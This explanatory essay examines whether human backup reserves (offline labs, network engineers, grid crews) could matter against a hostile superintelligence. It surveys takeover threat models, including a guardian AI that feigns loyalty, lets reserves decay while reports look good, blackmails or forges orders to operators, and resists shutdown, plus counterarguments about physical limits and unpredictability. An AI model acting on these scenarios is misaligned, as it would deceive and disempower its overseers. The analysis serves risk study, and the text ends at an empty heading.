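# Would human backups be useless against a hostile superintelligence?

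## The claim and the terms it uses

A human backup is a set of skills, staff, equipment and organisation that people keep so they can act without an AI they normally rely on. Hospitals and airlines keep similar reserves for ordinary breakdowns. The dispute is over a much worse case, in which the AI is far more capable than any person and works against people. Some writers think no backup could make much difference in that case.

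Suppose a group of countries uses one AI to watch hospital and sewage data for new diseases, defend computer networks against intruders, and balance supply and demand on the power grid. The countries also pay for a reserve of a few thousand people who drill twice a year. Some can identify a pathogen in laboratories that have no link to the AI, others can rebuild networks from clean copies of the software, and grid crews can open and close breakers by hand. Then the AI turns on the people it was protecting. It hides the first cases of an outbreak, lets intruders into the hospitals' networks, and cuts the power to the reserve's laboratories. The reserve responds, but according to the claim, nothing it does will change the outcome.

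### The terms

The AI in this example is a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Sotos's *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, depicts a hypothetical superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 fields. He uses the term "savant" for software, such as a pocket calculator, that beats them in only one or a few.

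A guardian AI is a superintelligence that people rely on to protect them from large dangers. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) sketched an early version with access to worldwide surveillance, control of a massive force of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation. It would block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel wanted it to be only mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes.

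An effector is anything through which a mind changes the world. Goertzel's robots and factories are effectors, and so are weapons, networks, and people whom the AI has persuaded or paid. A guardian needs effectors to protect anyone, so it would already have them if it turned hostile.

The claim is interesting only if the human backup is real. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with firms that depend on AI, gives three conditions for a human fallback: the firm staffs it, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. If the old manual process has decayed, the firm has no real fallback, even if its risk register lists one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, adds that operators should know exactly who can shut the AI off and what triggers the handover, and that managers should have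 watched a team run the system safely without AI. The reserve in the example passes all of these tests. But they only test whether people can do the AI's job, and a crew could pass them all without ever having faced an opponent.

The last term is the capability gap, the difference between what the AI and the people opposing it can work out, plan and carry out. It has no agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write a related quantity as

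$$G(t) = C_{\rm AI}(t) - C_{\rm control}(t)$$

where the first term stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time *t*, and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither term has an agreed measure, so they treat the subtraction as shorthand. A widening gap may still be safe if the safeguards have margin to spare, and a steady one may already be unsafe. They also leave recovery after a catastrophe out of the control term and treat it separately. A backup belongs partly on each side of that line, since the same crew might help to stop an attack or help to rebuild after it.

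In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure, but do not say what the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity mostly reflects what a model can work out, while what it can carry out also depends on its effectors.

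While the guardian works, people have its help, and their joint ability is very high. When it turns against them, they lose that help and face it as an opponent. The claim depends on the gap in ability that opens then, between the AI and people with whatever tools still work.

### Three ways a guardian can fail

In a silent failure, a bug or a hardware fault stops the guardian and the systems it ran, but the AI does not attack. In the example, the grid crews take over the breakers and the laboratories start testing samples themselves. They may do it badly, because balancing a grid by hand is hard, but nobody is trying to make them fail. The claim does not cover silent failures, so someone can accept it in full and still want to pay for the reserve in case one happens.

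A hostile failure involves an adversary, which can be the guardian itself. In that case, the adversary is already inside the system, with its sensors and access intact. It may also have scheduled the reserve's drills and ordered the spare breakers, and would then know where the crews are and what they can do.

The claim covers a rival AI that defeats the guardian as well as a guardian that itself turns on people. Goertzel considered the worry that someone might build a technology smarter than his AI Nanny. He replied that the Nanny could stop them in time because it would be watching people much as a highly intelligent person might watch the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. Elsewhere in the essay, he allowed that someone might sneak a comparable system past its defences. Such a rival would have to seize or destroy the guardian's effectors before it could use the world as the guardian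 did, and it may know little about the reserve. But it would also have just beaten the best defender people had.

Operators in a control room may find these failures hard to tell apart, because a dead screen looks the same in the first hour whatever caused it. A silent failure can also lead to a hostile one, since a guardian that has halted no longer holds off rivals.

### The argument in steps

For a hostile failure of either sort, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

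1. The adversary outclasses people in every skill that decides the conflict.
2. It can turn that advantage into control of the physical world before people can respond.
3. It can foresee and neutralise whatever people have kept in reserve.
4. So the reserve does not change the outcome.

The first premise does not follow from the definition of superintelligence alone. A mind could beat people in 17 of 20 fields and still be only their equal in a field that decides the fight. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that no such field exists, or that the AI can steer the conflict away from it. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, describes a scale on which a weak AI might just obey, one with roughly human power might make deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. The argument is about the top of that scale. Its premises do not describe a partial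 adversary, meaning a hostile AI that is short of machines, time or unity, or is superhuman only in some fields.

The second premise is that the adversary has effectors, or can get them before people can notice and act. Sotos compares an AI without effectors to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move or speak. Such an AI would harm no one. A guardian that runs the grid already has effectors.

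The argument needs a third premise because someone could grant that the AI will take control of the grid, the networks and the hospitals, and reply that the countries built their reserve for that situation. The crews rely on their own radios, fuel and breakers, which the first two premises leave untouched. Under the third premise, the crews lose those too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophy paper, includes a version of this premise, in which a superintelligence would anticipate attempts to shut it down and put countermeasures in place beforehand. Sotos attributes a broader version to Bostrom, in which the AI foresees and evades every defence people devise. Sotos himself thinks it is a mistake to conclude that defensive work is wasted.

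The claim compares how the same hostile failure would turn out with and without human backups. The backups are useless with respect to a given good outcome if that outcome is equally likely in both cases. The claim is conditional, so a person who makes it need not think that a hostile failure is likely, only that backups would not help if one happened.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, reached a conclusion similar to the claim about refuges, which are well-stocked shelters with people trained to rebuild civilisation. He wrote that building one is a bet that a catastrophe occurs, that the people inside survive it, and that they then have advantages which let them help civilisation recover when others could not. He listed "runaway AI" and alien invasion among the cases where the second part of the bet fails, because such a powerful hostile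 force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. However, he called refuges "of limited use" in these cases rather than useless, and shelters are only one kind of backup.

Beliefs like this affect what people study. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that little work has been done on handling loss-of-control incidents because people assume nobody could manage them.

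### Five things "useless" might mean

The conclusion speaks of "the outcome" as if there were only one. Yet people might want several different things from a reserve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, which is a good deal wider than defeating whatever caused them. For a reserve facing a hostile AI, there are at least five jobs at which it might fail:

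- It might be unable to win, which means ending the AI's power over people.
- It might be unable to delay the AI, so that the attack succeeds just as soon as it would have anyway.
- It might be unable to deter, so that the AI attacks when it would have attacked anyway.
- It might be unable to raise the cost, so that the AI spends no more machines, energy or computing power on the attack.
- It might be unable to help some people survive who would otherwise have died.

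Delay is the easiest outcome to separate from winning. Sotos imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and at once devises a plan that people could not resist. The plan needs something that does not yet exist, such as seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, and people can interfere until the doses are made. If the reserve's laboratories find and shut one of the production sites, they might gain six weeks, though people may still lose after that. The argument would then be right that the backups would not win, but wrong that they could not delay the machine. The value of the six weeks depends on what else can happen in that time. People might disperse, or engineers might get another AI working on their side.

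A reserve that is certain to lose a war can still prevent it, because deterrence works by changing the AI's decision before any fighting starts. Let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning, $G$ what it gains by winning, $C$ what it loses in carrying out the attack, and $N$ what it gets if it leaves people alone. If the AI weighs these quantities, it attacks when $pG - C > N$. Suppose the reserve is certain to lose, so $p = 1$, and let $G$ be 100 and $N$ be 90. With no reserve, $C$ is 5, so attacking leaves the AI with 95, and it attacks. If the reserve raises $C$ to 8, the AI is left with 92 and still attacks. If the reserve raises $C$ to 15, attacking leaves only 85, so the AI does better by leaving people alone.

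These numbers are only an illustration, and an AI that valued control enough would have a $G$ that no reserve could offset. The third premise relies on the AI having the foresight to neutralise a reserve. Deterrence needs the same foresight, because consequences that the AI does not foresee cannot deter it. But the AI might foresee an easy way to disarm the reserve, in which case $C$ hardly changes. If the AI expects people to use the reserve to switch it off, the reserve can even make attacking more attractive, because leaving people alone is then worth less to the AI and $N$ falls.

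Survival is a separate question from winning. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, possibly in comfort, but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation's future. Suppose some of the grid crews and their families hold out in a mountain valley with a small hydroelectric plant, while the AI runs everything else and never gives up control. The reserve has failed to win and humanity is disempowered, but people are alive who would otherwise be dead. Beckstead's remark about survivors is aimed at this hope. For the argument to hold for survival, its defender has to show that the AI would find the valley and bother to attack it, not only that it would beat the crews in a fight over the grid.

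A reserve can also succeed at the hardest job, permanently ending the AI's control, and fail at the most basic one, keeping people alive. For example, the AI might release a pathogen that goes on to kill everyone, even though the crews cut the power to every machine it runs on a week after the release.

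## The case that human backups could not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument with the most confidence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think an AI might begin by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it. It could also break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually control robots and other machinery directly. Their conclusion that humanity would lose takes into account everything people have, in use or in reserve, so it applies to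 human backups too.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, but AISafety.info argues that they would lose if they all banded together against humanity, even with equal numbers, because people make better decisions. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would beat people. Chimpanzees could hardly prepare a reserve that people would fail to find or understand, and people may be no better at preparing one against a superintelligence.

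*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes a review of the book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questioned whether greater intelligence brings greater power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, far cleverer but not in control. A member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but had very little of their power, because most of today's power came from accumulated culture. Another member replied that early humans still spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did.

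The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about an AI that has only raw intelligence, but better evidence about one that also has the knowledge and tools people have built up, as a guardian would. Chimpanzees are still alive, however, and so are orangutans, although AI Frontiers notes that people destroy their habitat while mostly wishing them no harm. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that people would not win than that nobody would survive, because survival depends on what the stronger side wants to do with the land.

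AISafety.info uses chess to explain how anyone could know the winner in advance. Nobody can reliably predict the moves of a grandmaster such as Magnus Carlsen, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but an amateur can still predict losing to him. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, a program that beats every human player. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and its overall direction an "easy call". Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is widely used, calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people, in a remark quoted in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025).

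In chess, the prediction that the stronger player will win rests on a long record of games between strong and weak players. No such record exists for contests between superintelligences and civilisations. MIRI relies instead on the many skills, such as Go, in which AI passed the best humans soon after it became competent. That pattern is real, but it comes mostly from tasks with clear rules and scores.

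The inference also needs a large and complex space of strategies, as AISafety.info acknowledges. A careful child can draw with Carlsen at noughts and crosses every time, because the game has too few moves for his skill to matter. A crew with a hand-operated breaker is in a similar position, as long as the contest is only about the breaker. But the AI can also go after the crew's fuel, their orders, or their trust in whoever raises the alarm, and it can start years before anyone touches the breaker. MIRI thinks people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss nearly all the possible ones. Isolated laboratories and private radios are attempts to limit the AI's options, and the argument assumes that such attempts fail.

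MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts at once and needs only one to work. Suppose it makes $n$ independent attempts, each with a chance $q$ of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a hostile AI makes ten attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. A human reserve that halves the chance of each attempt lowers this to 65 percent, which is a large gain in safety. With thirty attempts, the same reserve only lowers it from 99.9 percent to 96 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since an early failure could warn people about the rest. Still, the reserve's value shrinks as the number of attempts grows. It reaches zero only if the AI has unlimited attempts or the reserve does nothing against any of them.

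### Two hundred years a week

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive advantage to come from technology. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of their book, quotes them comparing the battle to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. MIRI says people would face, at a minimum, the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about two hundred years of thinking every week.

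The cavalry comparison is worse for backups than the chess one, because more training, fresh horses or a reserve regiment would not save the cavalry. Backups preserve skills people already have, and practising those twice a year would not help much if people lose because of something nobody has invented yet. Planners could not easily stock the right countermeasure either. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book, points out that a scientist in 1850 would have had great trouble guessing the inventions of the next hundred years.

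MIRI concedes that thinking 10,000 times faster does not mean inventing 10,000 times faster. A car that is 100 times faster does not make a trip to the shops 100 times faster, because of traffic and time spent in the store. MIRI replies that a fast thinker can work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. According to the supplement, the remaining need for experiments "probably would not be much hindrance". How much of the two hundred years remains depends on how many experiments an invention needs. The cavalry comparison assumes the weapons are already built.

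### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom breaks the vague phrase "better at making decisions" into six "cognitive superpowers", skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The last column below applies each one to the reserve of laboratories, network engineers and grid crews.

| Superpower | Its use to the AI | What it could mean for the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | A skill the AI lacks today may not be lacking for long |
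| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | The attack comes when the crews are tired or busy elsewhere |
| Social manipulation | Getting support and escaping human control | Some reservists doubt the alarm, or work for the AI |
| Hacking | Taking hardware, money and infrastructure | Isolated laboratories are safe, but their suppliers are not |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance | The crews meet something they have never trained for |
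| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | The AI owns the firm that delivers the fuel |

An AI can also use one skill to gain another. For example, an AI that is very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself social skills. A gap that people find in the AI's abilities may therefore only be temporary.

Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation (*Superintelligence 8*). The reserve is part of that civilisation, so an AI with the strategizing superpower can, by definition, out-plan the governments, the armies and the reserve's own planners put together. This makes the first premise of the argument true for such an AI, but leaves open whether any real AI would have that superpower. The second premise also remains open, because the AI would still need effectors to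 carry out its plan.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs no smarter than humans could defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He made the case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes.

He imagines that a company develops, around 2036, an AI that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it. If training takes an amount of computing $C$, and one copy uses $c$ in a year, then the computing that produced the first copy can run

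$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

copies for a year. Using estimates of both quantities from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million copies. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. With 300 million copies and 3,000 people in the reserve, there would be 100,000 AIs for each reservist.

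The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He agrees that people's ability to switch off servers would hinder the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around this, for example by recruiting people to rent property and servers for them.

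Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs acting together, which he assumes at the outset. If they were divided, the 300 million would not all be on one side. People often object that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs share goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, only the totals on each side matter. The AIs people had turned to for help might be among those coordinating, including any AI tools kept by a human reserve. Engineers rebuilding networks from clean copies of the software would work much faster with an AI assistant, but if it were one of the coordinating AIs, they would be giving an attacker access to those networks.

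*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay, reaches the same conclusion by arguing that the AI only has to be slightly and consistently better at decisions than any combination of people opposing it. Suppose a conflict consists of many independent decisions of equal weight, and the AI has a 55 percent chance of winning each one. It would win the majority about 84 percent of the time over 101 decisions, and more than 99.9 percent of the time over 1,001. But if one decision settles everything, such as whether a crew reaches a switch in the first hour, the AI's chance is still 55 percent. A small advantage becomes decisive only over many decisions, so a reserve that could end the conflict quickly would have a fair chance against the AI.

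### When human help gets in the way

Cotra describes a later stage at which people could contribute nothing. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she measures automation by asking what would happen to a sector's output if every person left it. Write $Y_1$ for the output with people and $Y_0$ for the output once they are gone. The loss from removing them is

$$h = 1 - \frac{Y_0}{Y_1}$$

In every major sector today, $h$ is 100 percent. Tractors and combine harvesters make farming much more productive, but they would produce nothing without people. Cotra calls the point at which $h$ first drops below 100 percent "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AIs starts to reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", $h$ becomes negative, and output rises when the people leave. Chess has already reached supremacy. A person paired with a chess program contributes nothing, though the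 pair can draw against another program if the person defers to their own program on every move.

AI production, in Cotra's sense, covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the equipment inside them, and power plants. Adequacy at AI production roughly marks the beginning of self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and multiply itself if every human died. Supremacy at AI production comes well after that. It would require such a wide range of scientific and physical skills that Cotra thinks AI would also be supreme in practically any contest with a measurable physical outcome, from mining ore to blowing something up. People trying to help achieve that outcome would then be "worse than useless". By then every country would also depend on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

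If people still had a friendly AI of that standard, the reserve's grid crews would only slow it down and should not be used. In a hostile failure, however, people have no such AI. Suppose a friendly AI could keep 100 towns supplied with power on its own but only 95 with the crews involved, while the crews alone could manage 10. Once the AI has turned hostile, the choice is between 10 towns and none. Whether the crews can keep those 10 supplied depends on how the AI responds. Production supremacy is a problem for the crews mainly because the hostile AI has the automated factories and the automated army.

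### A guardian starts on the inside

In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice, and escaping human control if it needs to. A guardian could skip much of this, because people have already given it the sensors, machines and authority that another AI would have to steal. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. A guardian becomes indispensable once people rely on it, even if it is perfectly loyal at the time.

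A superintelligence's place in society could protect it regardless of how clever it is. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on why people might be unable to unplug an AI, attributes the difficulty to how the system relates to the society around it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that a superintelligence might be so deeply embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that trying to shut it down would cause widespread disruption. For example, grid crews who cut its power might also cut power to hospitals. The superintelligence would know which hospitals were at risk, and it might threaten to make the damage worse.

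How much the guardian can do against the reserve in advance depends on its role. If it only knows about the reserve, it can strike the laboratories first or plan around them. If it runs the reserve, it can let the reserve decay while the reports look good, by sending the best crews to easy drills and putting off repairs. If it designed the reserve, a weakness may have been there from the start. Every spare breaker might depend on the same part, for example, and the guardian might have written the test they all passed.

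Planners could keep the guardian out of the reserve, but they would then have to design, buy and train without the guardian, their best engineer, and the reserve would probably do worse in a silent failure. They would also have to hide the reserve from a system that watches for new diseases, network intrusions and unusual loads on the power grid. A guardian with the worldwide surveillance that Goertzel imagined would probably notice a few thousand people meeting twice a year. But it would know less about the reserve than if it had learned what was in it, and much less than if it had built it. The guardian's inside position is the best reason to expect it to beat a reserve, and it is also the part of the argument that people can change most beforehand.

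The guardian could defeat the reserve without dealing with the reservists one at a time. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how people might lose power to AI, treats organisations as the real obstacle and says individuals put up almost no resistance once the AI has defeated them. It imagines an AI that quietly gains control of the company hosting it, perhaps as an adviser whose recommendations managers follow without understanding them. A reserve is also an organisation, and its several thousand capable people cannot function as one if nobody can call the crews out, pay them or tell them which message to believe.

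### A rival that has beaten the guardian

An outside AI may know much less about the reserve. The argument in its case is instead that it would beat people because it beat the guardian, which was stronger than people.

This argument is sound if strength is a single quantity. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives an example from the video game Dota 2, in which 1,500 extra rating points make a player's team about three times as likely to win as to lose. If people are rated 2,000, the guardian 5,000 and the rival 6,500, the rival is a 3-to-1 favourite against the guardian and a 27-to-1 favourite against people. On such a scale, any opponent that can beat the guardian can beat people more easily.

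But a rival that can beat the guardian may still be unable to beat people. Suppose it is superhuman only at finding flaws in software, and it disables the guardian through one of them. That flaw would not stop the crews who open breakers by hand, and the rival may have no other way to stop them. *Superintelligence 8* notes that AI agents might have very different skill profiles, so such a rival is possible, although it would be a partial adversary and not a superintelligence.

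*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that the program beats every human at chess even though it does not understand every position better than every human. Similarly, an AI might win a fight for control of the future without leading in every field. To win, people would need the AI to be weak in an area that could decide the fight, and they would need a way to keep the fight in that area.

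The inference also works without ranking strength on a single scale. The guardian had armies, engineers and governments on its side. If the rival defeated all of them together, it should be able to defeat those that are left, since losing an ally does not usually make anyone stronger. This version is harder to rebut, but it does not apply to a reserve that took no part in the first fight, such as laboratories that stayed offline and crews that stayed at home, because the rival has not beaten them yet. It also does not apply to people whose main weakness was their dependence on the guardian.

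### Does the argument risk being wrong?

Someone who proposes a defence may be told that the AI would find a way around it. If they ask how, they are told that nobody can know, because anyone who could predict the method would be as clever as the AI. The same answer could be given to any defence, so it is natural to suspect that nothing could count against the claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, make a charge of this kind against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their main concern is the book's theory of what AIs will want, which they call "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and not about earlier systems. They also reject the book's sharp line between a time before an AI can kill everyone and a time after. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take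 over the world, and that AIs will also spend time in that middle region. They want to use this period to make AIs safer. A reserve would also be most likely to matter during this period.

*Are you just pessimistic?*, another supplement to the book, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an argument rather than just gloomy stories. S.K., a commenter, answers the Mechanize essay line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. points out that no known AI can survive without people or take over. An AI that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing by it, so the fact that none has tried is a weak test.

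That reply weakens the use of today's peace as evidence. The grandmaster comparison also answers the demand for a method, since it shows that a prediction can be reasonable, and can turn out wrong, without specifying one. A single game could refute an amateur's prediction that he will lose to Carlsen. The claim about backups is harder to check, because the full test would be a real hostile failure. The claim still has content, but it warrants less confidence than a prediction about chess.

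If the claim is right, human backups should make less and less difference as AIs weaker than a superintelligence improve, even when the crews are well drilled and the AI is short of machines. Researchers could test this by setting successive AI models against the same isolated team in a simulated network and comparing the results with and without the team. A steady fall in the team's contribution towards zero would support the claim. If the contribution levelled off well above zero, defenders of the claim would have to explain why a still more capable AI would be different.

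Kraus complains that the book assumes the AI will succeed. Three of its chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that gets past a series of obstacles until it rules the world. Kraus reads the obstacles as points where people could have done better, by heeding warning signs, securing the AI's files, or having cheaper AIs monitor it. In the story, the company does no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. Kraus finds it implausible that the world would still be so careless once an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as Sable can. The European Union already has an AI Act, so the story looks wrong at least on regulation.

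Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable's route is only one of many, and that a superintelligence would find another if people blocked it. Their argument would then depend on the number of possible strategies, and the story would add little support. The complaint is also a weaker argument for backups than for prevention, because most of the obstacles Kraus lists would make it hard for an AI to gain a first foothold, which people would already have given a guardian. His doubt about speed still applies to a guardian. He writes that a superintelligence might learn a great deal from simulations and old data, but that inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories could still be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

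## The case that superior intelligence still faces physical limits

Sotos, who thinks defences are worth building even against a superintelligence, argues that the danger lies in a system's effectors, the means by which it acts on the world, rather than in the mind that directs them. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had no mind, and snakes have tiny brains, yet their bites kill about 100,000 people a year. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he commanded the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done that in Switzerland, where he would have had no such apparatus.

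These examples show that an ordinary mind can be deadly when it has powerful means of acting on the world. They are weaker evidence about a brilliant mind with limited means, because it might use those to gain better ones. For example, Stalin would have had little power as an exile in Switzerland, but a superintelligence starting from the same position might end up owning the banks.

Sotos makes a better argument in the "Mistaken Hopelessness" section of his paper, which is that a superintelligence would need time to carry out its plans, and people would have a chance to interfere before it finished. In one of his examples, a machine that still has to obtain billions of smallpox doses is superintelligent but not yet invulnerable. Another plan needs 5G transmitters spaced every 1,000 feet across the world. Covering the land alone would take about 1.6 billion of them, and factories making a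 million a day would need more than four years.

But they can only use those four years if they know what the transmitters are for, and a guardian could order them under the pretence that they were ordinary phone masts. A guardian may also have little need to wait. Sotos warns that a new superintelligence would not have to invent anything if people had left it enough dangerous tools, so he recommends restricting the tools beforehand, as the United States has spent decades doing with its nuclear weapons. This advice is hard to follow for people who want a guardian, because they have to give it tools, but they could still withhold some, such as the machines that synthesise DNA.

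### Counting a superintelligence as dangerous people

Sotos also estimates how much danger a superintelligence would add to a world that already contains dangerous people. He imagines $N$ people who each know how to end civilisation, and who each have a probability $P$ of doing it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts $y$ years is $(1-P)^{Ny}$. Setting this to one half and solving for $y$ gives civilisation's median lifetime:

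$$LD_{50} = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{N\,\ln(1-P)}$$

With 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. If a superintelligence counts as just one more dangerous individual, it raises the total, $N$, to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding a superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos calls superintelligence unimportant because this reduction is roughly proportional to $1/N^2$.

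The result assumes that the superintelligence has the same $P$ as a biologist. Sotos also considers a much more murderous one, with a $P$ of 5 percent per year. He counts it as 50,000 extra people with the biologists' ability, but argues that this many people are likely to have that ability before any such machine exists. The table keeps his 3,000 biologists and changes only the AI.

| AI's chance of ending civilisation each year | Median lifetime of civilisation |
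|---|---|
| No AI | 231 years |
| One in a million | 231 years, less 28 days |
| 5 percent | About 13 years |
| 50 percent | About 1 year |
| 90 percent | Under 4 months |

An AI with a 5 percent chance therefore shortens this civilisation's life by about 218 years. Sotos notes that the shortcut of counting the AI as some number of people becomes inaccurate above about 10 percent a year. At 90 percent, it gives 900,000 people, while the exact formula gives 2.3 million.

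The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Three thousand biologists working alone do not learn from one another's failures, and the formula leaves out learning by keeping $P$ the same every year. A superintelligence could learn from each attempt. It could also raise other people's chances by sending them designs or switching off the systems that catch them.

Suppose a guardian had been cutting each biologist's annual chance of ending civilisation to one in ten million, which gives a median survival time of 2,310 years. If the guardian merely stops working, the median drops to 231 years. If it turns hostile, with a 5 percent chance per year of ending civilisation, the median drops to 13 years. Much of the damage comes from losing the protection, which would happen even if the guardian failed without turning hostile.

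Assessing human backups is easier if the 5 percent is split into the chance that the AI attacks and the chance that an attack succeeds. For example, the AI might have a 10 percent chance of attacking each year, with half its attacks succeeding. A reserve that halved the success rate would raise the median from 13 years to about 24. If backups are useless, the success rate would stay the same. Sotos's formula cannot show whether a reserve would lower the success rate, because that rate is one of its inputs. The formula also leaves out an AI that takes control but keeps civilisation running, since Sotos counts only collapse and extinction.

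### Limits on prediction

The argument's third premise is that the AI can foresee what people have kept in reserve. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, looked for limits on foresight that would hold for any mind. They imagined a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics, since a less capable mind could not do anything that this one cannot.

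They point out that a superintelligence can fail to beat people at a task for two opposite reasons. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses. Or it may be so hard that nobody can do it well. Their examples of the hard kind come from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size $\epsilon_0$ and doubles every $d$ days, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit $\epsilon_{\max}$, which happens after

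$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\epsilon_0}\right)$$

days. Suppose errors double daily. Measuring the system a thousand times more precisely then buys about ten more days of forecast, and measuring it a million times more precisely buys about twenty. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments can push such a limit back, but quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements.

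Heninger and Johnson think human behaviour may have a similar limit. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. It is an open question whether this chaos affects the whole brain and what a person does next. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person.

A hostile superintelligence would not need to predict each person's behavior to manipulate many people, because the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. Suppose an AI sends a forged order to 1,000 grid operators, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of believing it. The AI can be almost sure that between 250 and 350 will believe the order, even though it cannot predict which ones. Chaos helps people more when the AI needs to deceive one particular operator, such as the only one on shift at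 a substation.

Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that an intelligent agent does not have to forecast everything, because it can act. People prepare for weather they cannot predict, and a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that do not depend on anything unpredictable. Another commenter noted that small nudges can steer a chaotic system, and others replied that this works only as long as the nudges continue. An AI that has persuaded a crew member may therefore lose its influence over her after she spends a few months at an offline station.

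People can also deliberately make themselves harder to predict. If the crews roll dice to decide which depot to use, the AI cannot work out their choice by studying them. Random passwords give similar protection. Ten characters drawn from the 26 letters and 10 digits can form about 3.7 million billion passwords, and a superintelligence is no more likely than anyone else to guess a randomly chosen one on the first try. It is much more likely to guess a password based on personal details, such as the name of the operator's dog.

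### Experiments take time

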